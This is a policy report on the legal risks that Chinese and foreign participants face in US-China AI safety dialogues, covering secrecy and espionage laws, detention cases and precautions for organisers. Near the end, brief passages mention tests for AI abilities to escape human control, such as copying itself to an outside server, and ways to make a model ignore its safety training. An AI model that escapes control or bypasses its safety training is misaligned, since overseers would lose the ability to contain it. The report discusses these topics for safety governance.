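Disclosing work secrets carries more legal risk when the recipient is foreign. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally supplies "state secrets or intelligence" for a person or organisation outside China. A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines "intelligence" as matters that involve national security and interests and are not yet public, or that under regulations should not be made public. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors China, provides the Chinese text and a partial translation in *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used*.

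Information can be intelligence even if no official has classified it. A ministry's unpublished draft of an AI testing standard might be an ordinary work secret if a Chinese official showed it to a friend at another ministry. If he gave it to the American evaluator, a prosecutor could call it intelligence, as long as it had some connection with national security and interests.

Under the same interpretation, a person who illegally supplies a foreigner with an item that has no secrecy stamp can still be guilty of supplying a state secret if they knew or should have known that the item concerned national security and interests.

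The sentence depends on the level of secrecy, the number of items and the harm.

| What the person obtained or supplied for a foreigner | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Confidential secrets or intelligence, in minor cases | Up to five years in prison, or a lighter penalty |
| A secret at the middle level, three or more confidential ones, or anything that causes serious harm | Five to ten years |
| A top secret, three or more at the middle level, or anything that causes especially serious harm | Ten years to life |
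| Any of the acts in the row above, with especially grave harm and especially bad circumstances | Death is possible |

Espionage is a separate crime under Article 110. It includes joining a spy organisation or accepting a task from one or its agents, and prosecutors do not have to show that anyone obtained a secret. The usual sentence is ten years to life, or three to ten years for less serious cases. Under the State Council's *Implementing Rules for the Counter-Espionage Law* (2017), the national security authorities decide which organisations and people count as spy organisations and their agents. The rules predate the law's 2023 revision, so it is unclear how far they still apply.

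The Criminal Law covers Chinese citizens abroad, so the Tsinghua professor could commit the Article 111 offence in Singapore. It also covers foreigners who commit serious crimes against the Chinese state outside China, but generally only if the act is also a crime where it happened. An American who hears something sensitive in Singapore therefore faces much less risk than the person who says it, at least until the American visits China.

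### What changed in the Counter-Espionage Law

The 2014 Counter-Espionage Law covered the theft or illegal supply of state secrets and intelligence. The revised *Counter-Espionage Law* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023), in force since 1 July 2023, adds "other documents, data, materials or items" that bear on national security and interests. It applies to foreign institutions and individuals even if they have no connection with a spy agency.

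The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, warned that the law leaves its terms undefined and that any document or data could be relevant to China's national security. The agency's job is to protect Americans from foreign intelligence services, so it tends to assume the worst about China. It is right about the missing definitions, but it omits the law's requirement that a person steal, spy out, buy or illegally supply the material, or direct, fund or collude with someone who does. Reading a published paper does not meet that requirement, but asking questions at a dialogue can look much like "spying out".

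The law also gives state security officers broad powers before any criminal case begins. They can check the identity of Chinese and foreign people, question them about relevant matters, and search the bags of suspected spies whose identity is unclear. To inspect phones, laptops and the programs on them, they need approval from a senior officer at city level or above, but not from a judge.

Officers can summon a suspected offender for up to eight hours of questioning, or up to 24 hours in complicated cases that might lead to detention or a criminal charge. They can also examine and copy documents, search premises and seize property connected with suspected espionage. People with relevant information must provide it truthfully.

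Someone whose conduct is too minor for a criminal charge can still receive a warning or up to 15 days in detention, and a fine, normally of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). The state security authorities impose these penalties without a trial. They can also order a foreigner to leave or deport them, and a deported person may not return for ten years, which could end a China specialist's career.

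In a criminal case involving national security, police can hold a suspect for up to six months before formal arrest at a place of their choosing, a measure called residential surveillance at a designated location. They can also refuse requests to see a lawyer during that period.

### Xue Feng and the oil database

Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, was convicted in China over information whose secrecy was disputed. He worked for IHS, an American energy information company, and helped it buy a database with the locations and other details of more than 30,000 Chinese oil and gas wells. State security officers detained him in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and a fine of 200,000 yuan for obtaining state secrets and illegally supplying them abroad.

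Xue argued that the database was the kind of commercial product that oil companies buy all over the world. His supporters said the authorities classified the information only after the sale. A higher court rejected his appeal in 2011, and China released and deported him in April 2015.

The court also convicted three Chinese men who had helped with the sale. One received eight years, the same sentence as Xue, and the other two received two and a half years each. Foreign news reports concentrated on the American, but a foreign buyer in a secrets case usually has a Chinese supplier, who has no embassy to ask for his release.

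The 2025 ban on classifying information that is already lawfully public might help a defendant like Xue today. He would still have to persuade the secrecy administration, whose appraisal would carry great weight in court, that the database was sold lawfully. The newer rules on combined data could count against him, because a database of thousands of wells reveals more than any single entry.

### Michael Kovrig and other foreign experts

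The work of Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, was closer to a policy dialogue. He was an analyst for the International Crisis Group, a non-profit that studies armed conflicts and publishes its findings. Chinese officers detained him in Beijing on 10 December 2018, nine days after Canadian police arrested Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at the request of the United States.

China accused Kovrig of spying to obtain state secrets and intelligence for foreign organisations. A court tried him in closed session in March 2021 but never announced a verdict. China let him leave on 24 September 2021, the day Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and flew home. China denied that it had held him in retaliation for Meng's arrest, but the dates make the denial very hard to believe.

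Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman whom China detained on the same day as Kovrig, later complained that information he had shared with Kovrig had reached the Canadian government without his knowledge. Canada reached a settlement with Spavor in 2024. Kovrig said he had never been a spy and had dealt openly with Spavor. The dispute shows how a private conversation can endanger one participant because of what another does with the information, though it doesn't justify either man's imprisonment.

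Japanese visitors have had similar experiences. In 2016, officers seized Hideji Suzuki, who had organised youth exchanges with China for decades, as he was leaving Beijing after a symposium. A court later sentenced him to six years for espionage. Suzuki says investigators objected to his asking a Chinese diplomat, over a meal, about the fate of a North Korean official whose purge was already in the news. He says the diplomat replied that he didn't know. The trial was closed, so outsiders cannot check whether prosecutors had stronger evidence.

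CISTEC's *On Recent Developments Concerning "National Security" in China* (2025) describes a Japanese woman who served a six-year sentence for espionage after a business trip, although her case did not involve state secrets. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade security, uses the case to warn its members that avoiding classified material is not enough to protect them. The warning is consistent with the text of the law, which makes it a crime to accept a task from a spy organisation, whatever information is involved.

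### A seismologist and a Myanmar scholar

The most relevant recent case for AI scientists is that of Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist who studies how to detect North Korean nuclear tests. Officers arrested him at Beijing's international airport in November 2024, after he visited relatives and academic institutions, according to The Pioneer's *China detains US Seismologist on espionage charges over nuclear test research* (2026). AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026) reported that his detention became public only in July 2026, when he was facing trial on spying charges.

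Chen's wife and US officials say investigators repeatedly questioned him about his research. He had done the research with Chinese academics, using public data and US government funding, and American authorities had approved it for release. The United States considers him wrongfully detained. China says it is handling the case according to law, and it has not published its evidence.

Detecting nuclear tests, like the chip monitoring on the invented group's agenda, is a form of verification that uses technical signals to find out whether a state is doing something it might prefer to hide. American approval to publish the work protects a scientist under American law, but China may still regard the same information as intelligence. If the accounts of Chen's interrogation are accurate, investigators wanted to know who paid for the research and what it was for, as well as where the data came from.

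In June 2026 China also arrested Min Zin, an American citizen who leads a think tank on Myanmar. Reuters' *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry confirmed the arrest and said he was suspected of spying and endangering national security. By late September, IANS's *Wrongful detention of American scholar in China sparks grave concerns* (2026) described fears that his detention would discourage critical research on China. Without more details from the authorities, other scholars cannot tell which part of his work to avoid.

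Chinese citizens who teach abroad are exposed as well. Chinese officers detained Yuan Keqin, a historian at a Japanese university, when he travelled to China for a family funeral in 2019, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to six years for espionage. The scholar in the invented meeting who teaches in the United States would have to consider this before joining a session in Beijing. Even if he had a green card, China would treat him as its own citizen and could refuse to let American diplomats see him.

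None of these people is known to have got into trouble over an AI safety dialogue. Chinese authorities evidently tolerate some meetings with well-connected Americans, such as Dennis Blair's delegation in October 2025, especially when a Chinese institution has invited them. But that tolerance is a political decision, and guests can't rely on it as a legal exemption.

### What the Ministry of State Security says about academic exchanges

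The Ministry of State Security said little in public until August 2023, when it opened a WeChat account and called on the whole of society to help catch spies. It has since published many warnings about contacts between Chinese scholars and foreigners.

In October 2023 the ministry publicised the case of a defence researcher surnamed Hou. It said an American intelligence officer posing as a consultant had befriended him while he was a visiting scholar at a US university, paid him for advice and later recruited him. In September 2024 the ministry warned Chinese students that foreign spies might pose as university scholars, research institutes or consultants.

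Intelligence agencies do recruit academics, so these warnings have a reasonable basis, but the same warning signs also appear in normal scientific friendships. The American evaluator might praise the Tsinghua professor's work, invite him to a conference, offer to pay for an article and ask what his government thinks.

The secrecy administration has a similar message for ordinary citizens. *Nobody Is an "Outsider" to Guarding State Secrets* (Ren Kai, 2026) criticises people who think secrecy concerns only government offices and staff with access to secrets, and urges readers to teach their families and friends about secrecy. A Chinese research institute republished it for National Security Education Day in April 2026. A young Chinese researcher who took the article's advice seriously might well decide not to answer a foreigner's email.

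### How far Beijing's explanations help

The Foreign Ministry usually answers foreign concerns by saying that people who obey the law have nothing to worry about, but this does not help someone trying to find out what the law covers.

Global Times (2024), a Communist Party newspaper, argued a year after the Counter-Espionage Law's revision that it had clarified which activities were lawful. It described the addition of documents and data as a moderate expansion. The argument holds for some parts of the law, such as the explicit classification of a cyberattack on a state body for a spy organisation as espionage. But the revision does not define "national security and interests", and its list of offences still ends with "other espionage activities".

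When new procedures for its officers took effect in 2024, the Ministry of State Security denied rumours that they would inspect every arriving traveller's phone. It said inspections were for people and organisations connected with counter-espionage work. That should reassure most tourists, but it is less reassuring for a former US official who has come to discuss military AI, since officers could easily decide that she fits that description.

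China's data-export rules are more helpful to participants. Since March 2024, organisations have been able to send data from academic cooperation abroad without a security review or other formal steps, as long as it contains no personal information or "important data". They need not treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them it is or announced it publicly, which is the reverse of the position under the State Secrets Law. However, the exemption covers only those formal steps, so an organisation that complies with the data-export rules can still leak a state secret.

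CISTEC suggests using the examples in a Chinese national standard on important data to work out what "national security and interests" might include. A company lawyer could reasonably start there, since there is no better guide. But the standard is voluntary and has a different purpose, so state security officers can interpret the phrase more broadly.

WilmerHale concludes that the ambiguity of the revised State Secrets Law leaves enforcement to officials' discretion. Later rules have reduced that discretion slightly for published research and routine scientific data, but hardly at all for conversations about unpublished government plans, which are what make a dialogue worth attending.

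The US Espionage Act of 1917 is also broad. It protects "information relating to the national defense", which need not be classified, and it has been used against policy advocates as well as spies. In 2005 prosecutors charged two lobbyists for a pro-Israel group with passing on information from officials, though they dropped the case in 2009. The former US official in the invented meeting could face charges if she revealed defence secrets to the Tsinghua professor, and the gravest cases can carry a life sentence or the death penalty. But the Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that prosecutors must prove intent or reason to believe that the information would harm the United States or help a foreign nation. A jury decides whether the information relates to national defence, and the defendant can call her own experts. In China, the secrecy administration appraises the information,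 and the much wider phrase "national security and interests" can cover economic and scientific matters unconnected with defence.

### The Tsinghua professor in Beijing

Suppose the Tsinghua professor hosts the third session on his campus. He can describe China's published AI rules and his own published research, and criticise American proposals freely. The legal risk begins when the former US official asks which parts of the joint statement Beijing would reject.

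If a Chinese participant answers an American's question by interpreting official speeches, he is doing ordinary political analysis. If he knows the answer because he attended a ministry meeting the week before, it may be a work secret. If the ministry was preparing for the next round of official talks with Washington, it could be a diplomatic state secret. The wording might be identical whether he was offering analysis or revealing a secret, so the American would not know which she had heard.

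His university may want to approve his part in the session. At Northwest A&F University, another Chinese state university, a secrecy committee reviews foreign exchanges. Its rules also have a category of "internal matters", which are not state secrets but are unsuitable for release at the time. If Tsinghua has a similar process, approval of his slides would help show that he acted in good faith, but it would not cover his answers to questions.

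The professor could reduce the risk by asking the ministry what he may say. But if he returned with approved talking points, an American prosecutor applying the Logan Act or FARA would be more likely to see him as a government representative. The safest course under Chinese law can therefore create legal problems for his American colleagues.

### The company engineer

The engineer at the private AI company seems to be in a better position, because his employer's trade secrets are not state secrets. Describing how the company trains its models may breach his employment contract, but that would be a private dispute with the company.

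An engineer's legal position changes if his company works for the government or the army. A test result from a model that a ministry uses could reveal something about the ministry's systems, and the contract may require secrecy. Even without such a contract, a large collection of test results might come under the rules on combined data. The engineer is unlikely to know everything his company sells to the state.

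Since September 2021, a separate Chinese rule has banned people from giving details of undisclosed vulnerabilities in network products to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. The rule was written for ordinary software and hardware, and it is uncertain whether a way to make an AI model ignore its safety training counts as a vulnerability. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the server running the model almost certainly does. The engineer should therefore not explain such a flaw to the American evaluator until his company has disclosed and fixed it.

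### The foreign visitor

The evaluator can attend the Beijing session, listen to the presentations and ask about published work. Her risk under Chinese law rises if she presses for unpublished information or accepts a document she should realise is sensitive. If the professor offers her a ministry's draft testing standard as a favour, she would be wise to ask whether it is public before opening it.

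A participant's contacts at home can also expose her to prosecution in China. Suppose an American intelligence officer hears about the trip and asks her to find out which Chinese laboratories are struggling to get chips. If she agrees, she has accepted a task from a foreign intelligence agency, which Chinese prosecutors could charge as espionage even if everyone she met told her only what was in the newspapers. A briefing she gives on her return is easier to defend if she had not agreed to collect anything, but Chinese investigators might not believe that she was asked only after the trip.

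The former US official faces the same rules, but her background looks more suspicious. Although her security clearance and former colleagues do not make her a spy, they would give investigators a reason to look closely at an awkward question or a private dinner.

The greatest danger may come from the British organiser's laptop. If it holds his notes from Singapore, officers who inspect it when he enters China could read what the professor and the engineer said there. He might lose the laptop and miss his flight, but the two Chinese participants could face a criminal investigation over what they said in another country.

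## How legal risk changes what participants say

A participant can avoid most of the legal risks of a dialogue by saying less. If the evaluator in the invented meeting repeats only what her company has published, export controls hardly affect her. If the Tsinghua professor recites China's official position, he reveals no secrets. Both would be fairly safe, but neither would learn anything that wasn't already public.

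When a rule is unclear and the penalty for breaking it is severe, an employer's lawyer may advise caution. The organiser may then drop difficult items from the agenda, and speakers may arrive with prepared remarks. There is testimony about each of these steps, but most of it comes from university scientists and nuclear experts, and very little from people who attend AI dialogues.

### From an unclear rule to a prepared speech

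The best evidence on the early steps comes from American investigations of scientists with ties to China. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and the theft of technology for China's benefit. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Some of the prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department announced the end of the initiative on 23 February 2022.

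In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, began a separate campaign, asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 the known cases involved at least 214 scientists, and 90 per cent concerned money or activities in China.

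Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with Chinese institutions or planned to. Some said they could still lawfully combine Chinese collaborations with federal grants, but that any reporting mistake might bring intense scrutiny. They often had to consult university administrators because the rules kept changing. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had all but closed their laboratory. Several had moved to new research topics.

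These interviews describe most of the steps by which an unclear rule can lead to a narrower research agenda. But they included only 12 people from five institutions, mostly in medicine and the life sciences, so they cannot show how common the experience is.

Employers can be stricter than the law. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, some American universities have tightened their rules on conference travel paid for by Chinese hosts, or banned it, because they fear losing federal research money. Yet the Justice Department has let a retired official accept such travel from a foreign government without registering under FARA.

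AI companies do not generally publish the advice their lawyers give to employees who receive an invitation, so this step remains undocumented for the people who matter most. The lawyers have reason to advise caution. If the evaluator reveals controlled information, her company's lawyer may have to explain why nobody stopped her, but nobody will blame the lawyer if the evaluator says too little. The Justice Department's September 2026 warning about foreign agents gives the lawyer another reason to advise against accepting.

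The fullest account of prepared remarks comes from talks on nuclear weapons. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, recalls that Chinese participants in the early rounds mostly delivered "pre-cooked talking points". Santoro heads the Pacific Forum, an American institute that helped run the talks. He says the two sides could examine ideas together only after several years, but he does not attribute the early talking points to fear of prosecution.

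People who attend AI dialogues also tend to cite politics when they describe their difficulties. In the Brookings podcast recorded in Geneva, Ryan Hass asked R. David Edelman what had held back their dialogue with Tsinghua University. Edelman cited mistrust between the governments and changes in their relationship, and neither man mentioned legal risk. But both are former officials backed by a large institution, and a young engineer who declined an invitation on a lawyer's advice would not have been on the podcast.

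### What researchers have measured

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities about their fears. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States and 45 per cent were avoiding applying for federal grants. One reason was fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms. Many dialogue participants could have a similar worry, since an honest scientist may still misjudge whether an explanation needs an export licence.

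The respondents were a convenience sample of people the researchers could reach and who chose to answer. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to take part, so the percentages may be too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, and the China Initiative ended during that time. The survey asked about grants and careers, but a scientist who avoids federal money might still speak freely at a private meeting.

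Publication records avoid the bias that arises when only some people answer a survey. Jia and colleagues compared how the output of two groups of US life scientists changed after the NIH investigations began: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China, and 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The scientists with Chinese ties published only about 2 per cent fewer papers in the main medical database than the comparison group, but citations of those papers fell by about 10 per cent. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, so travel restrictions are unlikely to explain all of it.

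Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, come closer to measuring a narrowed agenda. They matched 6,926 US scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the comparison group. They were also more likely to change topics, judging by the journals cited in their old and new papers. Many changed topic before they won any new grant, so new funding alone doesn't explain the change.

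Changing topic reduced the loss of funding on average, but it did not help scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology and electronics, scientists who changed topic lost even more funding. If dialogues work in a similar way, removing chip monitoring from the agenda might not protect a chip engineer from suspicion. The analogy is limited, because a funding agency judges a whole career, while a prosecutor needs evidence of particular acts.

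The China Initiative also affected researchers in China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimated that it cut yearly citations by 6 per cent for Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans, relative to those who had worked with Europeans. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that joint US-Chinese papers started to decline in 2019 and suggested that political pressure from both countries had contributed.

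All these studies count papers, citations or grants, and a private dialogue may produce none of them. The studies show that the investigations and the wider tensions changed scientific work, but they cannot separate the effect of fear from the effects of lost money or colleagues, because a scientist who loses a laboratory will publish less even if they are not afraid. The interviews suggest that fear, lost money and lost colleagues all played a part.

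Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed China specialists in 2018. Inside Higher Ed reports that 48.9 per cent had described a project in different words while in China. Almost a quarter had moved a project away from its most sensitive aspects, and 15.5 per cent had abandoned one. Greitens and Truex also found that scholars usually learned what was sensitive through hints and personal relationships, and less often through formal procedures.

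Researchers can change how they describe a project without censoring their findings. A researcher might use a bland title in Beijing to protect the people she interviews, then publish her findings in full at home. *Researching China in Hard Times* rejects the claim that China specialists as a whole soften their criticism to keep their visas. It also notes that both governments now regard these specialists with suspicion, a situation that participants in AI dialogues would recognise.

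A newer survey covered 362 China scholars in Japan in March 2025. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* reports that about 27 per cent had met obstacles to their research and 43.2 per cent considered political sensitivity when they advised graduate students. According to preliminary results from the same survey in *Researching China from Japan*, Chinese authorities had directly told only 11.3 per cent that their research was sensitive, but 32 per cent said recent detentions and similar incidents had influenced them. This suggests that a few arrests can affect many scholars whom no official has warned.

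No comparable survey of people who attend AI dialogues appears to exist. One would be hard to carry out, because participants would have to disclose what they left unsaid and why, and those most afraid would have the most reason not to answer. The law plausibly makes these meetings less candid, which would fit what scientists in other fields report, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Fear, trade secrets and loyalty

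Even if a survey recorded every silence, researchers would still have to explain it. An evaluator might refuse to discuss a failed test because she fears violating export controls, because her company wants to keep the result from competitors, or because she doesn't want to help a rival state. The other participants can't tell which reason applies from the refusal alone.

One way to find out why a participant stays silent is to ask what would persuade her to speak. If a clear letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be enough, the obstacle was legal fear. If she would still need her employer's consent, it was trade secrecy. If she would stay silent even with both, she has her own reasons, and changing export law would not get her to speak.

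The history of the nuclear talks suggests that politics and loyalty often matter more than the wording of the law. Chinese experts told the Americans that a country with a small arsenal needs opacity to deter an attack, so they would have had reason to say little about China's weapons even if disclosure had been legal. According to Santoro, the discussions became more open after several years and, five to ten years in, were largely immune from disputes between the governments. China convicted the geologist Xue Feng about six years after the talks started, so a severe secrecy law did not prevent this improvement.

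The talks worsened again as relations between the two countries deteriorated. From 2018 the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants fell sharply, and much of the funding then ended. The decline began five years before China expanded its Counter-Espionage Law.

The nuclear talks are an imperfect comparison for AI talks. The Chinese co-hosts were think tanks affiliated with the army and the Foreign Ministry, so their experts probably knew what they were allowed to say. A computer scientist at a university may have no such guidance, so an unclear secrecy law could matter much more to them than it did to an arms control specialist backed by a ministry.

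### A list of topics that should not leak

If the main concern is sensitive information, an organiser can try to choose topics that don't require any. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, drew up a list of such topics for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They looked for subjects that would be valuable to discuss and unlikely to cause "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about building AI systems with military or other dangerous uses. They also wanted to avoid "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means revealing how advanced a country's systems are when its government wants to keep that private.

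They judged each topic by reasoning about it, without testing the list at a real meeting. They also left out the risk that spies might target the participants.

Most of the recommended topics concern governance. Participants could compare how companies assess a model before release and how each country regulates AI, and discuss which risks need international agreements and which "red lines" no developer should cross. They could also discuss how to keep third parties from obtaining dangerous AI.

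Guest and Williams make narrower technical recommendations. They favour research on how AI systems behave when they interact, how to stop a system from seeking excessive power, and how to detect unusual behaviour. Work in these areas makes AI safer without making it much more useful to an army. The two are more cautious about training models with human feedback, which improves both safety and performance.

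Guest and Williams also divide tests for dangerous capabilities into two groups: tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, and tests for abilities that would help a system escape human control, such as copying itself to an outside server. They recommend sharing technical details only about the second group. Testers often have to draw out a dangerous ability to measure it, so a method for finding out whether a model can help build a weapon may also show a rival how to get that help.

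This would keep much of the evaluator's expertise out of the hypothetical meeting, because she tests for offensive abilities. The group could still discuss who should run such tests and how much access outside auditors need.

Guest and Williams consider several other subjects riskier, including each government's plans for AI and which dangers regulators should tackle first. They take no position on whether dialogues should discuss US export controls on China.

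A speaker can also reveal something by emphasis alone. If the American participants keep returning to biological weapons, their Chinese colleagues may conclude that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. That conclusion could be wrong, but a rule against sharing unpublished facts would not prevent them from drawing it.

Guest and Williams accept that their approach has a drawback, because several discussions would be more productive if participants could describe experiments with unreleased systems. They leave open how to weigh that benefit against the risk of a leak.

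The list is a security analysis, and following it does not guarantee that a conversation is lawful. For example, Guest and Williams suggest that participants could share their unpublished techniques for escape tests, but the evaluator would need an export licence to give such a technique to a listed organisation. The list would also discourage her from going into technical detail about a biology test that her company has already published, although export law lets her explain it.

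The same problem affects a later, more technical paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared four research areas and found that verification methods and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well. Chip monitoring is one such method, yet it is the hardest item on the invented agenda to classify under US export controls. Bucknall and colleagues mention that academics may have to check partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List. An organiser who chooses topics from their paper would still need to do both.

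### What organisers can do

The strictest precaution is to let participants share only public information. This mainly addresses export controls, and it works well because the EAR do not cover most published technology. It helps somewhat less under Chinese law, since a collection of public facts can still attract attention if the combination is sensitive. It gives no protection against the Logan Act or FARA, because a proposal to a foreign government can rest entirely on public sources. It also limits candour the most, because it excludes the unpublished fix that the evaluator's Chinese colleagues most want to hear about.

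Some meetings reduce legal risk by leaving out policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers technical research on AI safety and excludes policy research. It drew on a scientific exchange on 18 and 19 May 2026 among more than 100 people from 13 countries. A purely scientific meeting is much easier to defend under the Logan Act and fits FARA's academic exemption better, though the organisers may have chosen this scope simply to keep the work manageable. To reduce its risk in the same way, the invented group would have to give up its joint statement to the two governments.

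Reviewing the agenda in advance is a milder measure. A company lawyer can check the slides for controlled technology, and a Chinese university can check them for secrets. The review gives speakers evidence of good faith, but it does not cover their answers to questions. It can also encourage speakers to read out only the approved text.

Fictional cases can restore some of that spontaneity. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a dialogue in which American and Chinese experts worked through an imaginary accident between "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". An AI weapon had killed a pilot because its algorithm failed, and the participants discussed whether the other side would ever believe that. They could do this without describing a real weapon. A former US official said the exercise helped persuade the Chinese participants that they had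 to get beyond general principles.

Participants who want a firmer answer can ask BIS for a classification or the Justice Department for a FARA opinion. Neither covers the Logan Act or Chinese law, and a FARA opinion can take months. Participants also have to describe the meeting before it happens, and they can't ask about questions nobody has thought of yet. An unfavourable reply can leave the applicant worse off, because going ahead anyway would look like a deliberate violation.

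Telling the government about a meeting mainly helps with the Logan Act, because a clear statement from officials that they don't object could count as authority under the Act. The American team in Thailand met Pentagon officials before the dialogue and planned to meet them again afterwards. Such meetings are useful, but briefing officials does not amount to getting their permission.

Contact with the US government creates problems on the Chinese side. Edelman argues that Track II lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability", but that is harder to maintain when officials have approved the agenda. Chinese investigators might also ask whether the Pentagon had given the Americans questions to bring back.

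Separate funding reduces the risk under FARA and, in Britain, the foreign-influence register. If each side pays for its own flights and hotels, prosecutors lose one common sign that a participant is working for the other. Someone can still become an agent by acting on an unpaid request, so participants also need to decide for themselves what they will write and whom they will lobby. Separate funding hardly reduces candour and may even increase it, because guests find it easier to criticise a host who hasn't paid for them. But the money is hard to raise, and the nuclear talks, for example, ran out of funding.

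Meeting in a third country keeps foreign participants away from Chinese police powers and most of the work outside the United States, where FARA and Section 951 apply. Brookings and Tsinghua have held their dialogue in third countries and, during the pandemic, online, according to Brookings (2025). But the Logan Act still applies to Americans abroad, as Chinese secrecy law does to Chinese citizens, and the host country may require its own export licence.

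Meeting elsewhere also keeps participants away from useful people. CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, counts 22 meetings in the nuclear dialogue from 2004 to 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. In Beijing, the visitors had direct access to interested Chinese officials and experts, while the meetings in Hawaii were less formal. A meeting at a hotel in Singapore can also be informal, but it can't provide the access that visitors had in Beijing.

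Most dialogues have a rule against revealing who said what. It is the only common precaution meant mainly to increase candour, and it protects speakers from employers and hostile newspapers. But it is not a defence under any of the laws that apply to the meeting. A court can order an American to hand over notes, and a border officer in China can copy them from a laptop.

The organiser of the invented meeting therefore has to decide what to write down. A record of who paid, who set the agenda and who decided to publish the statement could help the participants under FARA. A record of each person's remarks would mostly help an investigator and would be particularly dangerous for the two people who live in China. He can keep the first record without ever making the second. If he has already recorded the remarks, deleting that record after an inquiry starts could be a crime, as Lu Jianwang's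 conviction for obstructing justice shows.

None of these measures prevents spying, and some participants don't expect them to. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said. People who attend to send a message may speak freely while watched, but this does not help a Chinese engineer whose own government is watching.

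### Would clearer limits help people speak?

Some restrictions could make a dialogue more candid. Speakers who have to guess where the limit is will stop well short of it. On this view, a precise rule, even a strict one, would address their legal fear by letting them talk freely up to the limit.

There is some evidence for this. The scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed complained about changing rules as well as harsh ones. Greitens and Truex found that scholars learn what is sensitive through hints, which helps explain why many of them change their wording without an official asking them to. The US government has also sometimes shared safety technology with a rival within a carefully chosen limit. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple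 enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Participants' experience may matter as much as the clarity of the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) found that China's nuclear scientists were willing to attend almost any kind of strategic dialogue, on friendly or contentious topics, because they had long experience of international exchanges. Officers of China's missile force had less experience and less expertise. The two groups worked in the same legal system, so the wording of the law can't explain the difference between them.

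Shared vocabulary also helps participants understand each other, but it doesn't help them judge whether a statement is legal. Retired general Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the Americans and Chinese had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published a joint glossary of AI terms in August 2024, and the nuclear experts had also spent several rounds on definitions.

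A clear rule can also silence people. Limiting discussion to public information is the clearest precaution available, but it excludes the most useful part of the evaluator's knowledge. Clear rules help participants most with things they are already allowed to say, such as a published result or a personal opinion about export controls. No study has compared dialogues with clear and unclear rules, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

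Legislators could create a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who meets certain conditions. Neither American nor Chinese law has one for AI safety dialogues. The nearest American model is the EAR's allowance for work on published standards, which lets engineers share some technology even with organisations on the Entity List. Britain's guidance on its foreign-influence register is another useful model because it gives researchers examples of joint projects that don't require registration.

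An American safe harbour for dialogues might cover unpublished test results that are not on the control list, if the group discloses its funders, takes no government's instructions and intends to publish its conclusions. It could also state that attending such a meeting is not by itself evidence of acting as a foreign agent. This would make it easier for the evaluator's lawyer to give approval. The safe harbour would not cover detailed chip designs, and it would have to allow for real security cases. Wang, in ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat but opposes the wrongful persecution of Chinese scientists. A spy could easily attend a meeting that met all the formal conditions, so the protection would have to end if a participant secretly worked for a government.

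Congress can't protect the Tsinghua professor from Chinese law. If Washington alone created a safe harbour, the Americans could speak more freely while their Chinese colleagues remained as cautious as ever. Critics of the nuclear talks already complained that Americans shared more than they received. Santoro replied that Washington publishes much of its nuclear information anyway, and that Americans gain a lot even from limited conversations because Beijing publishes so little. This argument is weaker for AI companies, whose most useful safety results are often unpublished.

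## Who is kept from taking part

Besides those who hold back during a dialogue, some people never attend one. Since early 2025, Chinese authorities have made it steadily harder for the country's leading AI engineers to travel abroad. American rules rarely prevent travel, but they give people with security clearances, laboratory jobs or federal grants reasons to decline an invitation.

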